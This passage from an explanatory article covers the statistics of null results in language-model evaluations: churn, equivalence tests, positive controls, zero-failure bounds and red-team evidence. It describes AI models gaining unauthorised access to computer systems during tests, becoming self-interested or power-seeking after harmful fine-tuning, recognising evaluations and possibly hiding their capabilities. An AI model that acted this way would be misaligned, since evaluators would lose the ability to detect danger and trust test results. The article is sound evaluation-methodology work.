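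Identifying which items have changed takes many more runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers per question from two versions of Llama and classified a question as reliably changed if the difference exceeded an estimate of the noise. By this standard, single runs missed 42% of the changed questions, and 25% of the questions they marked as changed had not reliably changed. But the standard is too lenient because it applies one average noise level to every question. More than half of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly in both versions, which lowers the average enough that a rise from five to seven right answers out of ten counts as reliable. A question with a constant 50% chance of a right answer would show a difference at least that large about half the time.

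### Tests on the whole distribution of answers

Right-or-wrong scores are unavailable for many open-ended questions, and they miss changes between two wrong answers or two versions of a right one. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, instead compare the full range of answers a model gives to two prompts:

1. Sample several answers to the original prompt and equally many to the perturbed prompt.
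2. Use another model to measure how similar in meaning the answers to the original prompt are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers to the perturbed prompt.
3. Calculate the distance between these two sets of similarities.
4. Shuffle the answers between the prompts many times and recalculate the distance. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

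The similarities among answers to the original prompt give a baseline for how much the model disagrees with itself. The shuffling is necessary because random variation alone makes the distance greater than zero. For example, telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor when answering a health question gave a distance of 0.22, which was not significant, while telling it to act as a comedian gave a significant distance of 0.32.

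A null result in this test means that the study detected no shift in meaning with its similarity measure and number of samples. Rauba and colleagues state that this does not show the two distributions are identical. If the measure treats two different drug doses as similar, the test could miss a change that matters to a patient. For one small model, Phi-3-mini, none of the eight roles had a significant effect, not even "comedian" or "child", so its null result for "doctor" is weak evidence that it is robust to irrelevant roles.

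With enough samples, a test for identical distributions detects differences too small to matter. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician Fisher was great, writing his name as "RA Fisher" in one version of the question and "R.A. Fisher" in the other. The model answered yes 87.0% of the time without the full stops and 94.8% with them. With 168,700 answers to each version, an ordinary test decisively rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions were equal.

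Their alternative allows for harmless variation in wording. The user first lists variants that should count as the same question, such as "Professor R.A. Fisher". The test estimates the share of yes answers for a sample of these variants and for the new question, then finds the variant closest to the new question:

test statistic = smallest |share for a variant − share for the new question|

It reports a difference only if this distance exceeds a threshold. In one run with 26 variants, the threshold was 8.5 points.

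A null result here means that the answers to the new question resemble those to at least one harmless variant. It does not show that the model is robust to rewording, because the more its answers vary between harmless variants, the more easily a new question's answers can match one of them. A very sensitive model therefore passes more easily. The method is useful for testing whether a change of content, such as calling Fisher a eugenicist, matters more than a change of wording. Testing robustness to the wording itself requires a fixed margin for how much answers may differ between variants.

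The test also requires many answers. In the Fisher example, Acharyya and colleagues could guarantee an error rate below 10% only with a budget of about two million answers.

### Is balanced churn harmless?

Some argue that nothing important has changed if a model gains as many right answers as it loses. Kübler and colleagues say that tests of model degradation should focus on accuracy, not churn. They point to two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B that a limit on churn would have treated alike. The version with 8.7% churn had practically the same accuracy as the original, but the version with 9.0% churn lost 0.8 points, which was highly significant.

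They also object that there is no principled null hypothesis for churn, because some occurs even without a real change to the model. But the null hypothesis can be that a change causes no more churn than repeated runs of the same model do, and Rane's special software made this testable with a baseline of exactly zero. Their main point still holds for users who care only about average quality. A company that uses a model to label millions of photographs may not mind which ones the model gets wrong, as long as the error rate stays the same.

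Other users need the decision in each case to stay the same. If a bank's updated software rejects a loan application that the old version would have approved, another applicant's approval doesn't help the person rejected. A hospital that has checked a model's advice on particular cases can't rely on those checks if the answers have since changed. For these users, 60 losses and 52 gains count as 112 changes, and the relevant null result is a small upper limit on churn.

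Even then, users have to decide what counts as the same. Restarting Rane's model changed 24.6% of its texts, 3.0% of its final answers and 1.4% of its results. Shewale and colleagues had their original and quantized reward models each choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The models chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, partly because of ties, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%. A student who wants the final answer would seldom notice the change, but a developer who trains another model on the chosen solutions would get quite different training data.

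Harmful and helpful changes that balance on one benchmark also may not balance in another use. Shewale and colleagues tested the same quantization method on mathematics problems with persuasive wrong solutions. The 60-to-59 balance had come from the smallest Llama version in one model family. Across four models from that family, quantization caused 73 harmful changes and 35 helpful ones. In a second family, it caused 13 harmful changes and 41 helpful ones. Users who rely on the changes cancelling out therefore need evidence that this happens in their intended use.

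Zero excess churn is also not enough for users who need consistent decisions. If two unperturbed runs disagree on 11% of items, about one case in nine will get a different result when someone runs the model again, even if the perturbation adds no churn.

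## Whether the test could have shown a difference

An unchanged score or low churn is not evidence of robustness if the test could not have detected harm. Suppose researchers add typing errors to 10,000 questions, but a bug sends the model the original questions in both conditions. At temperature zero, almost every answer stays the same, so the confidence interval is very narrow and the result passes an equivalence test at almost any margin. But the researchers would have obtained the same data even if typos ruined the model's answers. The standard error and the minimum detectable effect do not reveal this problem, because they describe only chance variation in the scores.

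### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The definition comes from the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which an international working group wrote for regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan.

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with an established one and patients do equally well on both. The new drug may work as well as the old one, or neither may have worked in that trial, perhaps because many patients did not take their pills. Finding a difference shows that a trial can detect one, but when a trial finds none, researchers need other evidence of its assay sensitivity, which is its ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

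If similar trials have regularly shown that the established drug beats a placebo, and the researchers ran the new trial equally well, the new trial could probably have detected an effective drug too. This argument doesn't work for conditions such as depression, where trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebos. A trial that compares the new drug, the established drug and a placebo gives more direct evidence, because if the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effective treatment.

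The guidance also covers trials meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect, a claim that closely resembles a robustness claim. It recommends that these trials ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect. The equivalent in a benchmark study is a positive control, a condition with a known effect, included to check that the test can detect one.

Researchers who hope to find a difference have a strong incentive to prevent errors that would hide it. The FDA guidance warns that this incentive is weaker when they hope to find none. Random noise is an exception because it makes equivalence harder to show. Benchmark authors who want to claim robustness therefore have good reason to reduce noise by adding items, but less reason to check that the typos reached the model.

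### How a benchmark loses sensitivity

#### Scores at the ceiling or the floor

Very easy questions can hide a harmful perturbation. Suppose a perturbation halves a model's odds of a right answer. If the model normally gets 80% of the questions right, its score falls to 66.7%. If it normally gets 99% right, its score falls only to 98.0%, a drop well within a 2-point margin. Very hard questions can also hide the harm, since a model that guesses among four options will score about 25% with or without the perturbation.

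In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), a language-model judge rated answers from Qwen2.5-7B and a 3-bit quantized version of it on a scale from 1 to 7. On 40 arithmetic word problems, the original model always received a 7. The 3-bit version lost only 0.09 points and passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3. On 40 harder mathematics and programming problems, the same version lost 1.11 points. Someone who tested only the arithmetic problems would have concluded that a badly damaged model was equivalent to the original.

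The judge could recognise arithmetic errors, although Kaplan writes that the ratings could not register them. Across all the methods tested, the judge rated each of the nine wrong arithmetic answers between 1 and 4. The 3-bit model produced only one of those answers, which suggests that the problems were too easy for the damage to cause many errors.

#### A perturbation that is too weak or never reaches the model

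If a perturbation reaches only some of the items, the observed effect shrinks in proportion:

observed effect = share of items altered × effect on an altered item

In the running example, the 10,000-item study found a loss of 0.8 points, with a 90% interval of −1.35 to −0.25, and passed at a margin of 2 points. If a bug had left three quarters of the questions unaltered, the estimated loss on the altered questions would be 3.2 points, with an interval of −5.4 to −1.0, and the study would no longer support a claim of robustness. Researchers can find such bugs by saving the exact text the model received and counting the altered questions.

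It is harder to confirm that a change to the model itself has taken effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on harmful medical advice and tested whether they became more self-interested on unrelated questions. A null result could have meant that the training had failed, so Kaplan also asked the models medical questions that were not in the training data. After training on harmful advice alone, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 53% of them, compared with 0.4% after training on correct advice.

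#### An insensitive scorer

Suppose a scorer catches a share h of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share f of right ones. If the true share of wrong answers is r, the scorer reports a share of f + (h − f) × r. A change in r therefore appears as

observed effect = (h − f) × true effect

Kaplan tested the medical-advice classifier on answers of known quality. It caught 77% of the harmful answers and rejected none of the correct ones, so the effects measured with it should be about 77% of the true ones. A scorer that catches 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones would show only 20% of the true effect, so a loss of 8 points would appear as a loss of 1.6.

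Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if the judge treats both versions of a model alike, unless a change falls entirely within its blind spots. A constant offset does cancel, but the formula shows that even a partial blind spot shrinks the measured effect. Scoring the same answers twice does not reveal the blind spot, because a judge that accepted every answer would agree with itself perfectly.

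Automatic measures can even improve as quality falls. Developers often check compressed models using perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. In a quantization study, Kaplan describes a response that degenerated into looping nonsense under another cost-saving method. Because repetition is easy to predict, the response's perplexity was 1.151, lower and so apparently better than the original model's 1.239.

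Pooling can also hide an effect. In a preliminary run of the study of harmful advice, Kaplan found that the overall alignment score fell by a non-significant 2.6 points, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

When two measures disagree, the one that shows no difference is not always wrong. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a model on insecure code, and separately on the same code presented as educational material. Earlier research had found that training on insecure code makes models misaligned (pursuing or endorsing harmful aims) on unrelated topics, and that the educational framing largely prevents this. A judge did not find this pattern in Nadaf's models, marking 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

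A more sensitive measure, based on how the first training step changed the probabilities of prepared answers, found the expected difference. The insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The judge may have been too coarse, since it used only about ten scores. But it assessed the models after 375 training steps, and by then their behaviour may not have differed.

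#### A model that recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a perturbation could cause harm in ordinary use that does not show up in the test. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Two judges gave Kaplan's own questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Across the 30 questions about self-interest, how test-like a question looked had almost no correlation with how much the answers changed after harmful training. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with 30 questions the 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends to about 0.36 in each direction, and the study had no questions from real users for comparison. Kaplan also notes that it does not address models that hide changes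 on purpose.

### Null tests and positive controls

Kaplan's quantization study combines several checks for these problems. It used 220 prompts, covering English and Chinese prose, programming, arithmetic and harder problems with checkable answers. For each prompt, Kaplan sampled two answers from the unmodified model and one from each optimized version. Each optimized version's score was its answer's rating minus the average rating of the unmodified model's two answers. With only one answer from the unmodified model, an unusually poor one would make every optimized version look better on that prompt.

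The two unmodified answers also provide a null test, which compares two conditions known to be identical. Their average ratings should differ only by chance, however strict or lenient the judge is. A larger difference would point to a fault in the judging or the analysis. The spread of the differences also shows how much noise to expect.

Another null test checked the software. In speculative decoding, a cheap draft model proposes each token and the full model decides whether to keep it. For a given token, let p be its probability under the full model and q its probability under the draft model. The strict rule keeps a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). The two routes by which a token can appear add up to the full model's probability:

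min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p

For example, suppose the full model gives "yes" and "no" a 50% probability each, while the draft model gives them 70% and 30%. The rule keeps five sevenths of the proposed "yes" tokens (50% of all cases) and every proposed "no" (30%). It replaces the remaining 20% with "no", so each word appears half the time.

Apart from rounding, strict speculative decoding therefore cannot change the quality of the answers, although it uses much more complicated software. If its ratings differ from the unmodified model's while the two unmodified samples agree, the software probably has a defect. Kaplan found two defects this way during development.

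The positive controls were two versions of early exit, which runs only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers and approximates the rest. In earlier experiments, they had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points.

Kaplan set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points before the main run. The table shows the average change in rating, with 95% intervals.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Second unmodified sample, compared with the first | −0.05 (−0.18 to +0.08) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.25) |
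| Strict speculative decoding | +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16) | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) |
| 4-bit quantization | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to +0.04) |
| 3-bit quantization | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |
| Early exit, milder version | −1.07 (−1.26 to −0.87) | Not tested |
| Early exit, harsher version | −1.67 (−1.90 to −1.43) | Not tested |

Four-bit quantization passed the equivalence test on both models, and 3-bit quantization was clearly worse. The positive controls make the 4-bit result more convincing because the same prompts and judge detected real damage in the same model.

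These controls do not show that the test could detect a loss as small as the margin. Both lost more than a point, over three times the margin, and the judge marked 11% and 19% of their answers as having gone off topic. A judge could notice such obvious failures and still miss a slight decline in every answer. A better positive control would have a known effect close to the margin, about 0.3 points. The judge's ratings on the harder problems partly fill this gap, since it never rated a wrong answer 6 or above. Prose has no answer key, so the evidence there depends more on agreement between judges.

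The evidence for the 4-bit result is also stronger for the average than for each kind of prompt. The study's table leaves two of Qwen's five domains undetermined, Chinese prose and the harder problems, although Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit models were indistinguishable from the originals within 0.3 points "in every test domain". For Chinese prose, the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to +0.10, so it doesn't rule out a difference larger than 0.3 points.

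In one null test, strict speculative decoding unexpectedly lowered Llama's ratings by 0.14 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Its answers to the harder problems averaged 1,185 tokens, compared with 874 from the unmodified model. Kaplan could not determine the cause. This matters for null results because an equal shift in the opposite direction could hide almost half of a 0.3-point loss. It does not undermine the 4-bit result, since Kaplan tested the 4-bit model without the speculative software.

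Positive controls can also support null results about a model's internal structure. Nadaf tested a theory that training can easily make a model misaligned because its training loss is unusually flat in one direction. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, while in an unusually flat direction it would rise with a higher power. Nadaf measured powers of almost exactly 2 in every direction tested. The same software returned 4.00 on a test case built to have a power of 4, so it could have detected the flatness the theory predicts.

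### A sound null result that missed a large change

A study can include a null test and a positive control and still support a false conclusion about the model. In the study of harmful advice, Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The model can write out its reasoning before answering, and users can switch this off.

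The main test measured how often the model declined opportunities to gain resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed. It had 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct advice, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of training in general. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions.

With reasoning on, the checks worked. Across 40 model set-ups, the difference between two samples from the same set-up was significant in two, the number expected by chance. The positive control, training on harmful advice alone, lowered the share of aligned answers by 12.1 points. The minimum detectable effect for the comparison at 75% harmful advice was 3.2 points.

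When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the observed effect was −1.2 points, with a 95% interval of −3.2 to +1.4. The 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero, and a repeat with a different random seed was also non-significant. On this evidence, the model appeared to resist harmful training even at that level. Kaplan then tested the same trained weights with reasoning turned off.

| Share of harmful advice | Effect with reasoning on (points) | Effect with reasoning off (points) |
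|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75% harmful advice, the effect with reasoning off was −30.4 points (95% interval −39.7 to −21.2). Two later experiments without reasoning gave −20.9 and −22.9 points, so the exact size is uncertain, but the effect was clearly large. The model also gave harmful answers to 42% of the new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

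The null result was correct for the configuration tested, but harmful training had changed the model's dispositions. The positive control did not reveal this because it used a stronger dose, training on harmful advice alone, which changed the answers even with reasoning on. The control therefore showed that the test could detect a change in the model that affected its answers, but not that every change would affect them.

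#### Why reasoning hid the change

A ceiling effect explains only part of the difference. The version trained on correct advice gave aligned answers 87.8% of the time with reasoning off and 96.6% with reasoning on, so there was less room for differences to show with reasoning on. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful advice cut the odds of an aligned answer to about a fifth of that version's odds. The same cut in odds from 96.6% would lower the rate by about 12 points, compared with the 1.2 points observed.

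In one of the later experiments, allowing only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the loss from 20.9 to 4.7 points, even though most of the reasoning was cut off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also appeared to hide some of the change, but less of it, and this result was uncertain.

Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly affected direct answers. Alternatively, reasoning may let the model's original safety training take effect again. The model did not seem to reason its way to a selfish conclusion and then conceal it. At 75% harmful advice, only six of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

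#### Limits of the null result

Even the claim about the model with reasoning on needs some qualification. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that used up their token limit and asked the question again. A later experiment instead cut off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. Under that method, training on 75% harmful advice had a detectable effect of −4.4 points. Discarding the longest attempts may therefore have removed some of the answers that training had changed most.

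Kaplan also ran the versions being compared on different servers, and the unmodified model's score had varied by up to 3 points between servers. The confidence interval does not account for this variation. A 3-point shift would extend the 90% interval beyond the 5-point reference limit. Kaplan had used that limit in planning but had not fixed it as a margin before the measurements.

The same caution applies to another null result in the study. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the untrained model, as if it had already given those answers. The model's self-interest score changed by only 0.9 points, but Kaplan ran this test with reasoning on. The model ran out of tokens and left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered, but none when the examples were correct, so the harmful examples did affect it.

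Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning both on and off. Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can also look for changes there. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, an internal measure related to power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But training on correct advice also moved this measure, about twice as far as the harmful content then did, so it indicates harm only when researchers compare it with its value after similar harmless training.

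### Looking for misalignment and finding none

Safety assessments often end in a null result, with evaluators finding none of the dangerous behaviour they looked for. Known cases can serve as positive controls for such a search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan did not cover a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth.

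Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents makes the null result stronger evidence, but four successes are a limited test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would recognise a very different incident.

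No comparable set of known cases exists for misalignment that has escaped every previous test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged it "very unlikely" that the models it covered had severe and pervasive misalignment that was still unknown, partly because of its alignment assessment. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight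 because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

These two judgements are compatible because Jurkovic and colleagues had another reason to think the risk was low. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and a future assessment that again finds no misalignment will need better evidence that it could have detected misalignment if it were present.

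## Zero observed failures and claims about the worst case

Some null results contain no failures at all. For example, a model might refuse all 300 harmful requests in a test, or still answer all 300 questions correctly after evaluators add typos. The formulas for paired comparisons do not work in this case. If no item changes, the churn is zero, so the standard error is zero and the confidence interval has no width, which would imply a certainty that 300 items cannot provide.

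### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so with more than about 30 trials the bound is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a 1983 article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

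| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

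Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the sets of harmful requests commonly used to test language models contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies used as few as 40. At 95% confidence, zero failures on 500 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, and zero failures on 40 prompts with a rate of up to 7.2%.

Evaluators can also use the formula to plan a test. To rule out a failure rate p with an error rate α, they need

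trials needed = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

A few trials without a failure can rule out a high failure rate, but ruling out a low one takes many more. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, calculate that if seven patients in a row keep their hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that a treatment causes hearing loss in fewer than 31% of patients. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as a possible rate of unsafe answers to a prompt, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without an unsafe answer.

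The upper bound is a pessimistic limit on the failure rate, not a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest estimating the rate as 2/(5n). In their example, a hospital changes its sepsis treatment and then has no preventable deaths among 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, while their estimate is 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But even at a 1% rate, there is a 61% chance of no preventable deaths among 50 patients, so the data are very weak evidence of an improvement.

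Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommend a prior distribution based on all the available information.

The bound also assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If it detects only a share h of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × h). For a scorer that detects 30% of failures, the bound after 300 trials with no detected failures is about 3.3%.

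### Related prompts count for less

Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template. Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 prompts, ten from each of 300 templates. If the ten prompts from a template always pass or fail together, the test has only 300 independent trials, and zero observed failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% instead of 0.1%.

Most cases lie in between. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones and the bound is 0.19%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this correction as a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of 0.14%.

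Repeated answers to the same prompt are also correlated. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had at least one such answer. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but not the share of harmful answers, which is what users would experience.

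### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. To measure what a clean red-team result is worth, Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is an unacceptable p_u, or that it is an acceptable p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The likelihood ratio here has the unacceptable rate in the numerator, so a value below 1 favours the acceptable rate. With no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, the ratio is 0.77 for an unacceptable rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. A reader who began with even odds would lower the probability of the unacceptable rate from 50% to 44%.

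This result is weak mainly because 520 prompts would seldom produce more than one harmful answer at either rate. The two rates are also close together, but even if the acceptable rate were zero, the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability would fall only to 37%.

The table gives the number of clean trials needed to reach three likelihood ratios when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

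| Unacceptable rate | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 0.1 | Ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The required ratio depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a ratio of 0.01.

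Kaur reviewed eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Zero failures on that suite would meet the regulator's standard for a harm rate of 1%, but not for 0.1%. For the rarest harms, Kaur concludes that no practically sized passive benchmark (one with a fixed list of prompts) is enough, and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence. A benchmark limited to 100,000 independent prompts cannot achieve even a ratio of 0.5 for rates below about 0.0014%.

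#### Clean results compared with a single failure

Kaur also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. If r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, the two results are equally strong when the unacceptable rate is approximately

crossing rate = ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r))

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this rate is 0.13%. Above it, the clean result is stronger evidence than the other result. The table shows the evidence from both.

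| Unacceptable rate | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 6.8 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.2 to 1 for the unacceptable rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.5 to 1 for the unacceptable rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.9 to 1 for the unacceptable rate |

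Kaur presents this as a defence of benchmarks, since a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. The 1% row shows that the comparison needs care. At that rate the model would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and at the acceptable rate it would produce between two and three, so a single failure is also evidence for the acceptable rate. A clean result and a single failure support opposite conclusions, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

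A failure that evaluators can reproduce shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

#### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

The harm rate in a test depends on the evaluators' method as well as on the model. Let q1 be the probability that a procedure draws a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it draws one from a safe model. After n independent attempts with no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

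[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a skilled team gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure by the team is then nine times as probable with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If a fixed list of prompts gets harmful answers in 0.1% of trials on unsafe models and 0.05% on safe ones, it would take about 4,400 trials with no harmful answer to provide as much evidence.

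If the team instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts are only 7.6 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failures are no evidence either way. Kaur therefore objects to judging a red-team method by its success rate alone. These percentages are hypothetical.

An attempt here means a whole campaign, so a tester who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has completed one trial, not 100. Estimating q1 also requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides what it can do.

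### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test. Evaluators first choose a threshold p0, the highest success rate they would tolerate on a dangerous task. As in an equivalence test, they can claim the capability is absent at that threshold only if the data reject the hypothesis that the model's true success rate is at least p0.

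When the model never succeeds, the test at the 5% level gives the same answer as the exact upper bound. Showing that the success rate is below 1% then takes 299 trials. But a model with a true rate of 0.1%, well below that threshold, has only a 74% chance of completing all 299 without a success. A plan that allows one success needs 473 trials and raises this model's chance of passing to 92%, with the same 5% limit on false claims.

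Evaluators have to choose between these plans in advance. If they start with 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only after seeing a success, they give a dangerous model a second chance to pass, and the error rate rises above 5%.

A sequential test lets evaluators check the results as they go. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. For example, suppose the ratio compares a true rate of 0.1% with the 1% threshold. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 1.009, and each success divides it by about 10. If evaluators claim absence only when the ratio reaches 20, they will do so wrongly at most 5% of the time. A run without any successes would end after 332 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing saves up to 40% of trials on average when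 the capability is absent.

They also give corrections for testing several capabilities. With ten capabilities, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of trials needed for each from 299 to 528. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited claims that a capability was absent rested on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policies.

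More trials do not help if the evaluators use the model badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A one-sided test of the original set-up could have correctly established a success rate below 10%, but only for that set-up.

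The objection matters less for a model whose test results are far below the danger level. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts the argument that a system is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm, provided the system's capabilities are low enough. It becomes less confident in that argument as test results approach the danger level.

### Average and worst-case invariance

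Average invariance means that a perturbation drawn at random from some source rarely changes the result. Worst-case invariance means that no perturbation in a defined set changes it. Zero failures in a random sample support the first claim but can provide only weak evidence for the second.

Suppose each question in a benchmark has 1,000 possible paraphrases, exactly one of which makes the model fail. The average failure rate is 0.1%. If researchers test 3,000 questions with one random paraphrase each, they have a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so a clean result is unlikely but possible. Yet the worst-case failure rate is 100%, because someone who tried all 1,000 paraphrases of any question would find the one that makes the model fail.

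Even the average failure rate depends on where the sample comes from. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Finding zero failures on the test prompts sets no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless evaluators can justify a link between the two. Real attacks may resemble the test prompts more closely than ordinary queries do, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare.

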